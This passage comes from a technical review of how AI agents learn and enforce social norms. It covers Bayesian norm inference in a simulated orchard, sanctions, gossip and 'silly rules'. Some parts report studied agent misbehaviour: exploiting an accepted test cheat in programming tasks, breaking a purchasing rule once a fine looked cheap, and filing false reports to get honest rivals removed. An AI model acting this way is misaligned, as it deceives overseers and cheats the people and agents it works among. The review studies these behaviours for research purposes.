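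It is uncertain how much of this applies to other models. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used only one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so a warning could not have raised its reporting rate. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem.

Mentioning a fine can make AI agents either more or less likely to follow a rule. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as purchasing assistants under a regulation that favoured certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the prompt reported a fine against another company, compliance rose from 8% to 92% in Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% in Gemini 3 Flash. But when the prompt stated the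 rule firmly and added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini's compliance fell from 100% to 34%. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, but the changes are too large to be noise.

Gemini's reaction makes economic sense. The fine equals the saving and probably won't be imposed, so an agent gains on average by breaking the rule. But this reaction does not fit the way Nest treats a tell, where news of any penalty makes the forbidden action look worse, if only slightly when the penalty is weak. A language model may take the rule as binding until someone mentions the fine, and then start treating the fine as a price. With such agents, a designer might do better to state the rule and leave out a weak penalty.

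Letting the agents punish one another may not help either. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), language models played a public goods game with the same return of 0.4 per token that the Valencia students had. Adding a costly punishment stage lowered their contributions. The models apparently lacked the students' sense of who deserved punishment, and tended to punish the more generous players. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no real difference.

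### Gossip

Gossip is verbal disapproval that goes to third parties. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests it in a donation game, where a donor can give up c to provide the recipient with a larger benefit b. The two never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour, but it can post a public comment on the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. In the next round, the donor becomes a recipient with a new partner. If agents help only those with a clean record, a donor gives up c now to receive b one round later, so giving is worthwhile when γb ≥ c, where γ is the discount factor.

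Six of the eight models never gave anything without gossip. With gossip, the models donated in 60% to 100% of rounds. The models that reason at length before answering mostly refused to give when they knew the game would end after a fixed number of rounds, with or without gossip, and cooperation generally fell as the discount factor fell. This suggests that criticism affects these models mainly as a forecast of lost help, much like the forecast in a Nest hint, and that disapproval itself doesn't affect them. When the researchers replaced the comments with a bare 0 or 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents shared a convention for what the digits meant, and several models did worse even with a convention. The study didn't test fines, so it can't show whether gossip works better than punishment.

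Agents also scold one another without any researcher arranging it. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied 39,026 posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that posts containing instructions drew a higher share of cautionary replies than other posts. *MoltNet* (2026) looked at communities on the site where a wave of off-topic posts had broken the local pattern. Thirty of these communities discussed the disruption, and 21 of those had at least one complaint about it. Manik and Wang identified warnings by keywords and could not tell whether anyone acted on them, so the scolding may have no effect.

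### False and mistaken signals

Nest's assumption that every signal is honest and correctly understood is hard to defend when agents compete. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let language-model agents report one another for breaking rules in three simulated settings: marketing on social media, rival chatbot services and a shared fishery. Any report removed its target from the game. The researchers had fine-tuned half of the agents on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the three settings.

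In the marketing and chatbot settings, these agents filed false reports against honest competitors, though nobody had trained them to, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt argue that the reports differed because a marketing agent gains from the removal of any rival, honest or not, whereas a fishing agent gains most from the removal of those that overfish.

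Gossip held up better against false reports. Zhu and colleagues added two agents who never gave, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still did better than the liars, because they checked public comments against their own experience and stopped helping the pair. One reason for the difference is that a false comment is only one piece of evidence among many, while a false report in the simplest version of Ye and Steinhardt's system ended the target's chances at once.

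Ye and Steinhardt then kept a reliability score for each agent, which falls further with each repeated false report. Their best mechanism removed half as many good agents as the simple one while removing the same share of bad agents, although no single design was best in every setting. A version of Nest for open systems would need a similar score, because κ doesn't depend on who sent a signal. The score would have to build up over many reports, because honest observers in Nest often mistake healthy agents for ill ones, and punishing every false alarm would soon teach them to keep quiet.

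## How can a newcomer infer rules that nobody states?

A newcomer can learn from warnings and fines only if somebody issues them, but it can also learn by watching other agents. Suppose a new agent enters the orchard and sees another agent walk past a ripe apple on a neighbour's plot. Nobody has told the newcomer about plots, but the other agent earns reward from apples and could easily have taken this one. Something probably held it back, and a rule against taking other agents' apples would explain it.

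Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan build their method on this kind of inference. Each learner assumes that the other agents may all be following one shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests. When an agent appears to act against its own interests, the learner treats this as evidence of a norm. Because it assumes the norms are shared, the learner can combine its observations of all the agents. One agent might avoid a particular tree out of personal dislike, but it's unlikely that they would all dislike the same tree.

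The learner also assumes that the others already know the norms for certain, which makes inference much simpler. Without this assumption, to interpret one uneaten apple, it would have to estimate how strongly the other agent believes in each possible norm, which depends on what that agent has seen others do, and so on. However, the assumption makes the learner misread other newcomers. If an agent takes a foreign apple because it has never heard of the rule, the learner treats this as evidence that there is no rule.

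### Do people reason this way?

Zhi-Xuan had already tested a similar idea on people in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019). Tan and Ong told 200 Americans a story in which Bailey finishes a restaurant meal and leaves the tray on the table, and Casey sees this. Participants thought a norm of returning trays was less likely once Bailey had left the tray, but more likely again if Casey then asked Bailey to return it. A second story, about littering, produced the same pattern.

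Tan and Ong asked some participants how likely people are to act in various ways, given what they want and whether a norm exists. They used these answers in several models to predict how other participants would infer norms and desires. For littering, the predictions of a model with both norms and desires correlated at 0.93 with participants' judgements, compared with 0.77 for desires alone and 0.46 for norms alone. In the tray story, though, desires alone did as well as the full model. Many participants were sure of the norm before they saw anyone act, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people learn a rule that is new to them.

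### Adding norms to a Markov game

A norm-augmented Markov game adds three things to a Markov game: a set of possible norms, each agent's prior beliefs about them, and the penalty each agent assigns to breaking them.

An agent's belief in a norm here is the probability it assigns to the agents, itself included, complying at least 1 − ε of the time, where ε is a small tolerated rate of violation. With four agents, 300 steps and an ε of 0.05, for example, a norm holds if no more than 60 of the 1,200 agent-steps violate it. This definition doesn't mention approval or punishment, so it requires much less than Bicchieri's account of human norms, and a habit that nobody cares about could satisfy it. To tell rules from habits, the learner has to rely on its estimate of what the agents would have done without a rule.

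The violation costs change what an agent tries to maximise. If h is the history up to and including the latest step, the new reward is

R′ = R(s, a, s′) − Σ P(ν | h) C(ν) ν(h)

The sum runs over all possible norms. As before, ν(h) is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. C(ν) is the cost of violating the norm, and P(ν | h) is the agent's current belief in it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan sum over sets of norms, which gives the same result. An agent therefore incurs the full cost only when it breaks a norm it is sure about.

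In the orchard, an apple is worth 1, each action carries a penalty of 0.01 and violating a prohibition carries a penalty of 1. An agent with a belief of 0.8 in the foreign-apple norm would still gain 0.99 − 0.8 = 0.19 by taking a foreign apple, while an agent certain of the norm would lose 0.01. These penalties are barely enough to deter an agent that is certain, so a designer who wants firmer compliance would have to raise them.

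C(ν) works like a conscience, because it applies even when nobody is watching. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that once all agents believe strongly enough in one set of norms, high enough violation costs guarantee that the set is stable, meaning that no agent gains by abandoning it. But the designer has to build those costs into every agent. Another maker's agent with a C of 0 could learn the norms perfectly and keep stealing apples.

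They acknowledge that their experiments concern how agents learn what the norms are, and they argue that motivation matters less for machines, since we can often design them to want to comply. They also allow for sanctions, which in this framework would give an agent evidence that a norm exists as well as a reason to obey it.

The formula also keeps an agent's desires separate from its norms, since R stays the same whatever the agent believes. Tan and Ong's participants, however, thought that someone would want to return a tray more if there was a norm of returning trays. The separation is still convenient for a designer, because the same norm can apply to agents with different goals.

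### Writing the rules down

To infer a norm, the learner needs candidate norms in a form it can check against behaviour. A prohibition has two parts, an action and a forbidden effect. In the foreign-apple norm, the action is moving to a cell, and the forbidden effect is that the cell holds an apple and lies in foreign territory. An agent violates the prohibition when it takes the action and the effect follows, so it may still move to a foreign cell that holds no apple.

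An obligation has a condition that triggers it, a condition that discharges it, and a deadline. For the river-cleaning norm, the trigger is 30% dirt and the deadline is 20 steps. The trigger also requires the agent to look like a cleaner, because some duties belong to only one of the three visible roles that agents in the orchard can have (cleaner, farmer or "egalitarian").

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan generated 68 candidate norms, 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations, by combining conditions like these with different thresholds and roles. Some are sensible, such as leaving an apple alone if it has few others around it. Others are arbitrary, such as not moving while facing north. One obliges agents to sanction anyone who violates a norm. The learner initially gives each candidate a probability of 0.05, so it doesn't start out favoring the sensible ones. It can't discover a norm that isn't on the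 list.

### From plans to probabilities

For each candidate norm, the learner works out how the other agents would behave if that norm were in force. It does this by planning on their behalf. Planning here means using a model of the environment to look ahead, whereas a Q-learner only adjusts its estimates after something has happened to it. The value of an action under norm ν is

Q^ν(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [ R^ν(s, a, s′) + γ V^ν(s′) ]

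T gives the probability of each next state s′, R^ν is the reward after any violation penalty, and V^ν(s′) is the value of the best action available in s′. Computing this exactly for the whole orchard would take too long, so the program simulates futures 20 steps deep from the current state and improves its estimates as it goes.

Obligations make planning harder, because a step that looks harmless now may leave an agent unable to meet a deadline later. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simplify the problem by having agents switch between two modes. Normally an agent collects apples and respects the prohibitions, ignoring any obligation that hasn't been triggered yet. When the river passes 30% dirt, a cleaner stops harvesting and looks for the lowest-effort permitted way to get the river cleaned, with a reward of 1 for finishing. If several obligations are triggered, it handles them in the order they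 arose. Because it doesn't plan for obligations in advance, a cleaner can go to the far end of the orchard when the river is 29% dirty and then have to hurry back.

The learner then turns these values into probabilities with a Boltzmann distribution:

P(a | s, ν) = exp(Q^ν(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q^ν(s, b))

The sum in the denominator covers every action b that the agent could take. Better actions are more likely, but worse ones always have some probability. If the learner instead assumed that agents never make mistakes, a single violation would rule out a norm for ever.

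Finally, the learner updates its belief by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of a norm when the observed action is likelier with the norm than without it. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that the norm holds divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × P(action | norm) / P(action | no norm)

### A worked example

Suppose a newcomer is watching agents that have a foreign apple within reach. It calculates that an agent would take the apple with probability 0.6 if there were no norm against it and 0.05 if there were one. I invented these two numbers, but Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did use 0.05 as the prior probability that a norm exists.

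The starting odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. An agent leaves the apple alone with probability 0.95 under the norm and 0.4 without it, so each abstention multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.4 = 2.375.

| Abstentions seen | Odds | Belief in the norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.053 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.297 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.705 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 3.98 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 9.45 | 0.90 |
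| 7 | 22.4 | 0.96 |

After five abstentions, the newcomer is about 80% sure that the norm exists. If somebody then takes an apple, the odds fall to one twelfth of what they were (0.05 / 0.6), and belief drops to about 25%. The newcomer now needs five more abstentions to get past 95%. Without the theft, two more would have been enough. One violation cancels out nearly three abstentions because theft is much less likely under the norm than restraint is without it.

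Abstaining is weaker evidence of a norm when an agent has little reason to take the apple. If the agents' own trees were full, they might take a foreign apple only 10% of the time even with no norm. Each abstention would then multiply the odds that the norm exists by at most 1 / 0.9, and the newcomer would need to see at least 56 in a row to reach a probability of 0.95.

The invented norm is also stricter than the published settings imply. If the norm changes only the immediate reward, a penalty of 1 per violation reduces the chance of theft from 0.6 to about 0.36. The newcomer would then need to see 13 abstentions to raise its belief in the norm above 0.95, and one theft would cancel only about one abstention. It could still collect that much evidence fairly quickly by watching three experienced agents.

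All of these calculations require the newcomer to know what the others want. In the orchard it knows this because everyone gets the same reward for an apple. It also sees every action and has a reasonably accurate model of how the orchard works. In an open system, an agent might leave apples alone because its owner has no use for them, and a learner that assumed it wanted them would wrongly infer that it was obeying a rule. The method also counts five abstentions by one agent the same as five by different agents, although the latter should be better evidence of a rule because five agents are unlikely all to have unusual owners.

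### Judging each norm separately

The example had only one candidate norm. With 68 candidates, any combination might be in force, so there are 2⁶⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁰) possible normative systems, too many for a learner to update its belief in each one after every step.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use a mean-field approximation, which replaces a joint probability distribution with a separate one for each part. The learner keeps 68 probabilities, one per norm. To update its belief in a norm, it works out how other agents would act if that were the only norm in force, ignoring what it believes about the other 67.

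This makes the problem manageable, but it lets the learner count the same evidence twice. The candidate norms include one against taking apples on foreign land and a broader one against entering foreign land at all. An agent that walks past a neighbour's apple complies with both. Suppose each norm has a prior of 0.05 and predicts the same behaviour as the norm in the example. After seven abstentions, a learner that judges the norms separately is 96% sure of each. A learner that considered them together would be 98% sure that at least one holds but only about 50% sure of each, because each would explain the abstentions without the other.

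Statisticians call this competition between causes "explaining away", and the mean-field learner can't do it. It would adopt both norms and take needless detours around its neighbours' empty ground. Seeing somebody cross that ground would lower its belief in the broader norm, but such crossings might be rare in a small orchard. In the experiments, learners picked up many norms that nobody was following.

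### From belief to compliance

An agent that is 80% sure of a norm still has to decide whether to follow it. To apply the reward formula, it would have to weigh every possible set of norms by its probability, which is again too much to compute. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan offer two shortcuts.

One option is a threshold, where the agent ignores a norm until its belief reaches 0.95 and then follows it fully. The newcomer in the example would still take foreign apples after six abstentions and would stop after the seventh. This is predictable, but it doesn't account for how bad a violation would be. If the norm protected people from injury, a designer would presumably want the agent to comply long before it was 95% sure.

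The other shortcut is sampling, in which the agent draws a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, follows them for 10 or 15 steps and then draws again. At a belief of 0.8, it respects the foreign-apple norm in about four out of five draws. This makes its behaviour less consistent, but other agents see it follow norms it is unsure of. That matters when every agent is a newcomer, because with a threshold of 0.95 and priors of 0.05, none of them would follow any norm at first. With sampling, each draw contains 3.4 of the 68 norms on average, so the agents have something to learn from one another.

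### Earlier Bayesian methods

An earlier paper, *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016), uses Bayes' rule to identify norms in societies where agents often comply and often don't. Some programs before it looked for punishments, so they had little evidence when everyone complied. Another looked for states that agents always reached or always avoided, and in its simplest form it required full compliance.

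The agents travel through a network from a starting point to a destination, under norms such as "never visit node b". The observer compares each candidate norm with the hypothesis that there are no norms, using the route and any sanctions along the way as evidence.

Suppose a traveller can go from a to d through either b or c, and the observer expects 99% of travellers to respect any norm there is. Seeing a traveller go through c roughly doubles the observer's odds that there is a norm against b, and seeing one go through b divides them by 100. The observer then checks whether anyone reacted. Cranefield and colleagues assume that others nearly always see and punish a violation, and that an unjustified punishment follows only 1% of steps. With their settings, a punishment at b multiplies the odds by 98, which almost cancels the effect of seeing the traveller go through b. If nobody reacts,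 the odds fall by another factor of 50.

Punishment gives the observer more evidence in a society where violations are common. If 30% of travellers ignore norms, a trip through b only reduces the odds of a norm against b to 0.3 times their previous value, and a punished trip raises them about 29-fold overall. The observers in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments ignore sanctions, so they miss this evidence.

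The main test had seven true norms among 1,932 candidates. After 20 observed journeys with 1% violations, an agent guided by the norms inferred with the Bayesian method allowed itself about 96% of the permitted routes. About 65% of the routes it produced were compliant, but the rest broke a rule, so few designers would want to rely on the method alone. The earlier methods did far worse, mostly because they inferred so many norms that hardly any permitted routes were left.

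Both methods judge norms one at a time and need some idea of the other agents' plans. The later one improves on the earlier mainly by accounting for self-interest. Cranefield and colleagues' observer assumes that a traveller with no norms to follow is equally likely to choose any route to its goal, so a long detour around b is no stronger evidence of a norm than a short one. They suggest that weighting routes by cost would help an observer learn faster. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's planner does essentially that, since it expects agents to prefer whatever brings them more reward.

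In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) reviews methods of norm identification and warns that observers may struggle to identify prohibitions when everyone complies, because there are no violations to detect. But an observer that knows what agents would do without the prohibition can still learn from the absence of violations. The problem remains for prohibitions on things nobody wants to do, but missing one of those rarely matters unless the newcomer has unusual goals.

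The need for a fixed list of candidate norms is harder to accept, but it can be avoided. Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, define a grammar that can generate infinitely many norms, and they treat longer norms as less probable before considering any observations. Their program starts with a random norm, repeatedly replaces part of it, and tends to keep changes that explain the observations better. This is a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method, used to explore probability distributions that are too large to calculate directly.

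They tested it on a simulated robot arm that sorts blocks into three zones. Under the hidden norm, once a red block went into zone 1, the next block had to go into zone 2, although square blocks could go into zone 3. When no more than 25% of the runs ignored the norm, the program gave its highest score to the true norm or an equivalent one. But the separate searches didn't settle on the same overall distribution, so the program's confidence estimates are less reliable than its best guess. It also analyses a batch of past observations, whereas a newcomer in the orchard has to revise its beliefs as it goes.

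### Learning from punishment instead

Q-learning and other model-free methods, which involve no planning, offer a very different way to acquire norms. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) uses model-free agents in two Melting Pot games. In one, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Everyone gains if they all plant the same colour, but half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green.

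Agents can zap one another with a beam, and everybody learns of every zap. Each agent uses this public record to train a classifier, a neural network that predicts from a scene whether the group would punish the agent in it. The agent being trained then receives a small extra reward for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty for zapping otherwise. So if a few agents happen early on to punish those who don't plant red, others learn to expect this and join in. Groups of these agents coordinated better and earned more than groups without the classifier, though some settled on blue, which nobody preferred.

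These agents need far more experience. Vinitsky and colleagues trained the classifier for 50 million steps, while Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomers learned most of the norms around them within 300. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ. The newcomers start with a list of possible norms that includes the correct ones, a working model of the orchard and knowledge of what everyone wants. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents start with images and have no existing norms to discover, since the norms form as they learn. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that model-free learning is slow. Its model-free agent trained for a million steps on each hidden norm and still finished its task without a violation in at most 13% of tests. The three strongest language models did better in the same tests, but even they learned almost nothing from watching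 others comply.

A successful norm also causes trouble for an agent that learns only from punishment. Once everyone obeys, punishment stops and the classifier gets no new examples of what the group forbids. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training the classifier partway through, because when they let it continue, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. They couldn't establish why, but one likely explanation is that the classifier forgot the forbidden behaviour after it disappeared, which allowed the behaviour to return. A Bayesian observer doesn't have this problem as long as the temptation remains, because every apple left on the tree is further evidence of the rule.

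The Bayesian learner also ends up with a rule that it could state to another agent or apply on a plot it has never seen. A classifier only labels the scene it is given, so a designer has to infer the norm it has learned from those labels. But Vinitsky and colleagues' agents never need to know one another's rewards. Anyone on the road can hear a horn, whereas companies may want to keep their agents' goals secret and human drivers can't publish theirs.

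## How accurate is Bayesian norm learning, and can it keep norms alive?

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran four experiments in the orchard, with 13 runs of each condition. In the first, a newcomer found most of the real norms within 300 steps, but it also accepted about twice as many norms that nobody was following. The other three tested whether norms make the orchard more productive, whether they survive as newcomers replace agents that die, and whether agents can develop norms from scratch.

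### Four real norms and nine false ones

In the first experiment, the newcomer lives among three experienced agents, one in each role, who are certain of the same five norms. Two are prohibitions, including the ban on taking foreign apples. The other three are obligations, including that the cleaner has to clean the river and the farmer has to pay the cleaner in apples. The newcomer considers 68 candidate norms and accepts a norm when its belief in that norm reaches 0.95.

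After 300 steps, the newcomer's recall (the share of real norms that it accepted) was 0.83, and its precision (the share of its accepted norms that were real) was 0.32. It had therefore accepted about 13 norms, including about four of the five real ones and about nine false ones. The counts in the table are approximate because they come from averages over the runs.

| Steps watched | Recall | Precision | Real norms accepted | False norms accepted |
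|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 4.2 | 8.8 |

This is much better than guessing, since 13 norms picked at random from the list would include only about one real norm. But the newcomer was far too confident. If its beliefs were accurate, at most one in 20 of the norms it accepted would be false, but two in three were. Watching for longer made this worse, because in the second half of the episode the newcomer accepted about five more false norms and only one more real one.

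The number of false norms the newcomer accepts hardly depends on how many real ones there are. When the experienced agents followed a single norm, the newcomer still accepted about nine false ones, and precision fell to 0.06. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tested a society with no norms, but they report only that precision and recall were zero. Precision would be zero whether the newcomer accepted one false norm or 20, so it is unclear how many it accepted.

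### Where the errors come from

Many of the candidate norms overlap. The list includes a duty to clean the river at each of seven levels of dirt, from 30% to 60%, for each of the three roles. A cleaner that always starts at 30% also complies with the duties to start at 35%, 40% and so on. Because the newcomer judges each norm separately, it often accepts several norms that the same behaviour supports.

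Some of these mistakes are harmless. A cleaner that already starts at 30% loses nothing by also believing that it must start at 40%. Other mistakes would reduce how much the newcomer eats. If the real rule protects apples with fewer than three others around them, a newcomer that believes the limit is six will leave many apples it could have eaten. The published precision of 0.32 counts both kinds of mistake equally, so it probably understates how well the newcomer behaves.

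Newcomers can also mistake a situation that never arises for a forbidden one. For example, they wrongly learned that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because the agents always cleaned the river before it got that bad. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call these cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

It's unclear why this happens, since a situation that never arises shouldn't provide evidence about what agents would do in it. One possible reason is that the newcomer's planner looks 20 steps ahead. If agents had to stand still beside a filthy river, they would have a reason to clean it early, so the newcomer may treat ordinary cleaning as evidence of the false rule. It can't take into account that the cleaner's real duty already explains the cleaning. The false rule is harmless while the cleaner works, but if the cleaner broke down, the newcomer would stand still just when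 somebody had to walk to the river.

Of the real norms, newcomers had the most trouble learning the farmer's duty to pay. After 300 steps, their average belief in it was only 0.4. To pay, the farmer has to run after its cleaner and hand over apples, and it often fails. Newcomers assume that the farmer knows the norms and can follow them, so they tend to conclude that there is no duty. A person would usually consider that the farmer might have tried and failed. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that better learners should also distinguish a failed attempt to pay from the absence of a duty.

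Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, tried to keep agents from learning false norms in a medical setting, where such norms could be dangerous. Their agents can practise a candidate norm and check it against the healthcare environment, and they revise their beliefs more gradually. The agents learned two key clinical protocols from a list that also contained 30 control norms, without strongly believing any invalid ones. This is encouraging, but the check depends on an outside standard, such as whether a treatment works. A property rule in the orchard has no such standard, because the ban on foreign apples is a norm only if the other agents follow it.

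### Is 300 steps really so fast?

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast their 300 steps with the millions that model-free learners need. They cite *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020), where standard runs last 10 million steps. But the 24 agents in those runs face a harder problem. Each sees only part of the map and has to discover the rules of the game by trial and error. The agents also have no existing convention to copy, and must settle on one colour of berry to plant although four groups of them each prefer a different colour.

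The newcomer in the orchard sees the whole map and starts with a rule language, a list of candidate rules and a planner. This help makes it less surprising that the newcomer learns the norms in a few hundred steps.

The newcomer also relies heavily on simulation. Its planner looks 20 steps ahead and replans every second step. If it ran just one simulation for each of the 68 candidates every time it replanned, it would simulate about 200,000 steps per episode for every agent it watched. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that their method needs more computation at run time. In return, it needs less real experience, an advantage that matters most where a newcomer's mistakes have serious consequences.

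### Do the norms help the orchard?

The second experiment compared an orchard where the experienced agents followed all five norms with one where they followed none. The agents' combined reward rose steadily through the episode only when the experienced agents followed the norms. Few apple fields dried out in that orchard, while those in the other dried out quickly.

This result mainly shows that the designers chose good norms. Three of the four agents had those norms from the start, so most of the gain would probably have appeared whatever the newcomer learned. The researchers didn't include a newcomer that ignores norms for comparison, so they couldn't measure what learning contributed. The result is also weak evidence of how much harm false norms do, because only one agent in four was learning.

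Some of the five norms helped much more than others. Once agents met their cleaning obligations, the orchard stayed in better condition and reward kept increasing. The ban on picking apples in sparse patches had little effect. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that this rule helped the trees by directly reducing the agents' harvest.

### Passing norms to the next generation

In the third experiment, six agents, two in each role, live for a fixed number of steps. Three are experienced at the start. Their ages are staggered so that they don't all die together. When one dies, a newcomer with the same role replaces it and starts with a belief of 0.05 in every norm. The norms can last only if each newcomer learns them in time to demonstrate them to the next.

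The prohibition on picking in sparse patches survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, so that one of the six died about every eight steps. All the agents followed this norm, so a newcomer had five others to learn from, compared with three in the first experiment.

Even with lifespans of 600 steps, the society eventually forgot all the obligations. This surprised Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, because newcomers in the first experiment had learned most obligations within 300 steps.

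This is partly because the obligations belong to particular roles. A new cleaner can learn its duties only by watching the one other cleaner, even if that agent is unreliable.

The agents are also unreliable because of how they choose which norms to follow. In the first experiment, the experienced agents were certain of the norms and always followed them. Here, each agent samples a new set of norms to follow every 10 steps. If the new set leaves out a duty that the agent is in the middle of fulfilling, the agent abandons that duty and goes back to collecting apples.

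Suppose cleaning the river takes 20 steps, so the duty has to appear in two draws in a row. A cleaner whose belief in the duty is 0.95 will finish the job about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). If the next cleaner's belief settles at 0.90, it will finish about 81% of the time. If each new cleaner's belief equals the previous cleaner's completion rate, belief falls from 0.95 to 0.19 in five generations.

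A prohibition doesn't have this problem, because an agent with a belief of 0.95 respects it in 95% of draws without needing to remember anything from one draw to the next. Under the same simple rule, belief would stay at 0.95. The real learner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, so these figures only illustrate how the decline could happen.

An obvious fix would be to make agents finish any duty they have started before they draw again. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan didn't test this, so it is unclear how much of the forgetting comes from the random draws and how much from having only one agent to learn from. Either way, the forgetting is a serious weakness, because the cleaning norm is among those that die out, and the second experiment suggests that the orchard depends on cleaning more than on restraint in sparse patches.

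Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan take the survival of the prohibitions as a sign that norms may sometimes be evolutionarily stable, meaning that agents who ignore them couldn't take over the population. The experiment doesn't really test this, because all the agents were built to want to comply and an agent that collected more apples didn't leave more successors.

### Norms from nothing

The last experiment has no experienced agents. Three newcomers, one in each role, start with a belief of 0.05 in each of the 68 norms. They also sample which norms to follow, with a new draw every 15 steps. When one agent follows a norm it happened to draw, the other two may read its odd behaviour as a sign of that norm, raise their belief in it and follow it more often. A norm can spread this way even though no agent held it at the start.

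Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan track this with two averages of the agents' beliefs. If two agents believe in a norm at 0.95 and the third at 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.65. The geometric average, which multiplies the three beliefs and takes the cube root, is only 0.36. It gets close to 1 only when all the agents believe in the norm. In the experiment, the ordinary average rose gradually and the geometric average rose sharply later, so individual agents adopted norms first and the group agreed on them afterwards.

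The curves show only the five strongest norms that ended with a belief of at least 0.95, so they were bound to finish high. They show that agents can converge on a norm, but not how many other norms the agents still disagreed about.

The appendix lists the norms that emerged most often. It prints their frequencies as "0.61%" and so on, which must be a slip, since 0.61 is about 8 out of 13 runs. The list also repeats two norms with different frequencies, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. Read as fractions, they include:

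- Don't move when the river is more than 55% dirty (8 runs)
- Clean the river if you are an egalitarian and it is more than 30% dirty (8 runs)
- Don't move while facing east (6 runs)
- Don't take apples from foreign land (4 runs)

The second and fourth would be useful in the orchard. The ban on moving while facing east helps nobody, and the ban on moving beside a dirty river could do real harm. This mixture makes sense because an agent's belief in a norm grows when others appear to follow it, whether or not the norm benefits anyone.

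### The case for silly rules

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule silly if nobody else benefits directly when an agent follows it. Li and colleagues use similarly arbitrary rules for testing in NormGym. Human societies have many silly rules, and the people who follow them don't think of them as silly.

Among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, for example, men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, which they keep warm in smoke. On nine hunting trips that ethnographers recorded, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. The one man who makes his arrows with brightly coloured feathers is mocked and doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. An AI system that copied only the useful steps would make arrows that work but break the group's norms.

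Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help people judge whether their group still enforces its important rules. In their simulations, groups of 100 agents depend on bystanders to punish violations. An agent gains 1 when a bystander enforces an important rule in its favour and loses 1 when the bystander doesn't. Staying in the group is therefore worthwhile only if more than half of its members punish violations, and agents can't be sure how many do. When a silly rule is at stake, agents can see, without risking that loss, whether a bystander punishes violations.

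This matters most when agents are unsure whether others will enforce the rules. The researchers tested such agents in groups where 60% of members were punishers. When nine in ten interactions involved silly rules, and signalling that one would punish reduced an agent's payoff only slightly, about 75% of groups survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before stabilizing. When only 40% were punishers and leaving was the better choice, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

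Silly rules lose this benefit if agents already know how well their group enforces its rules. They then only make membership more burdensome, and groups with more silly rules shrink and collapse more often.

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found a different benefit. Their agents earned 4 points for each berry, but one kind was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate it, other berries became worth only 1 point. With no rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because its effect came too late for them to connect it with the berry.

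The researchers then made the poisonous berry taboo. Any agent that ate it appeared to the others in a different colour, and they could earn 15 points by punishing it. A punished agent immediately lost 35 points, so agents learned to avoid the berry. When the researchers added a second taboo, on a harmless berry, the agents learned more quickly to avoid the poisonous one.

A second, silly taboo gives agents more violations to punish early on, and they can use the same skill to enforce either rule. The researchers checked this by placing agents one at a time in an empty room. Those that had trained with the silly taboo were quicker to punish an offender and better at avoiding the poison.

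Groups with the silly rule earned significantly more only in the fourth, fifth and sixth of ten equal periods of training, and the difference in the sixth is not significant after correcting for ten comparisons. Agents punished one another partly because the researchers rewarded them for it. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown how such a reward would arise.

### Why the orchard doesn't get these benefits

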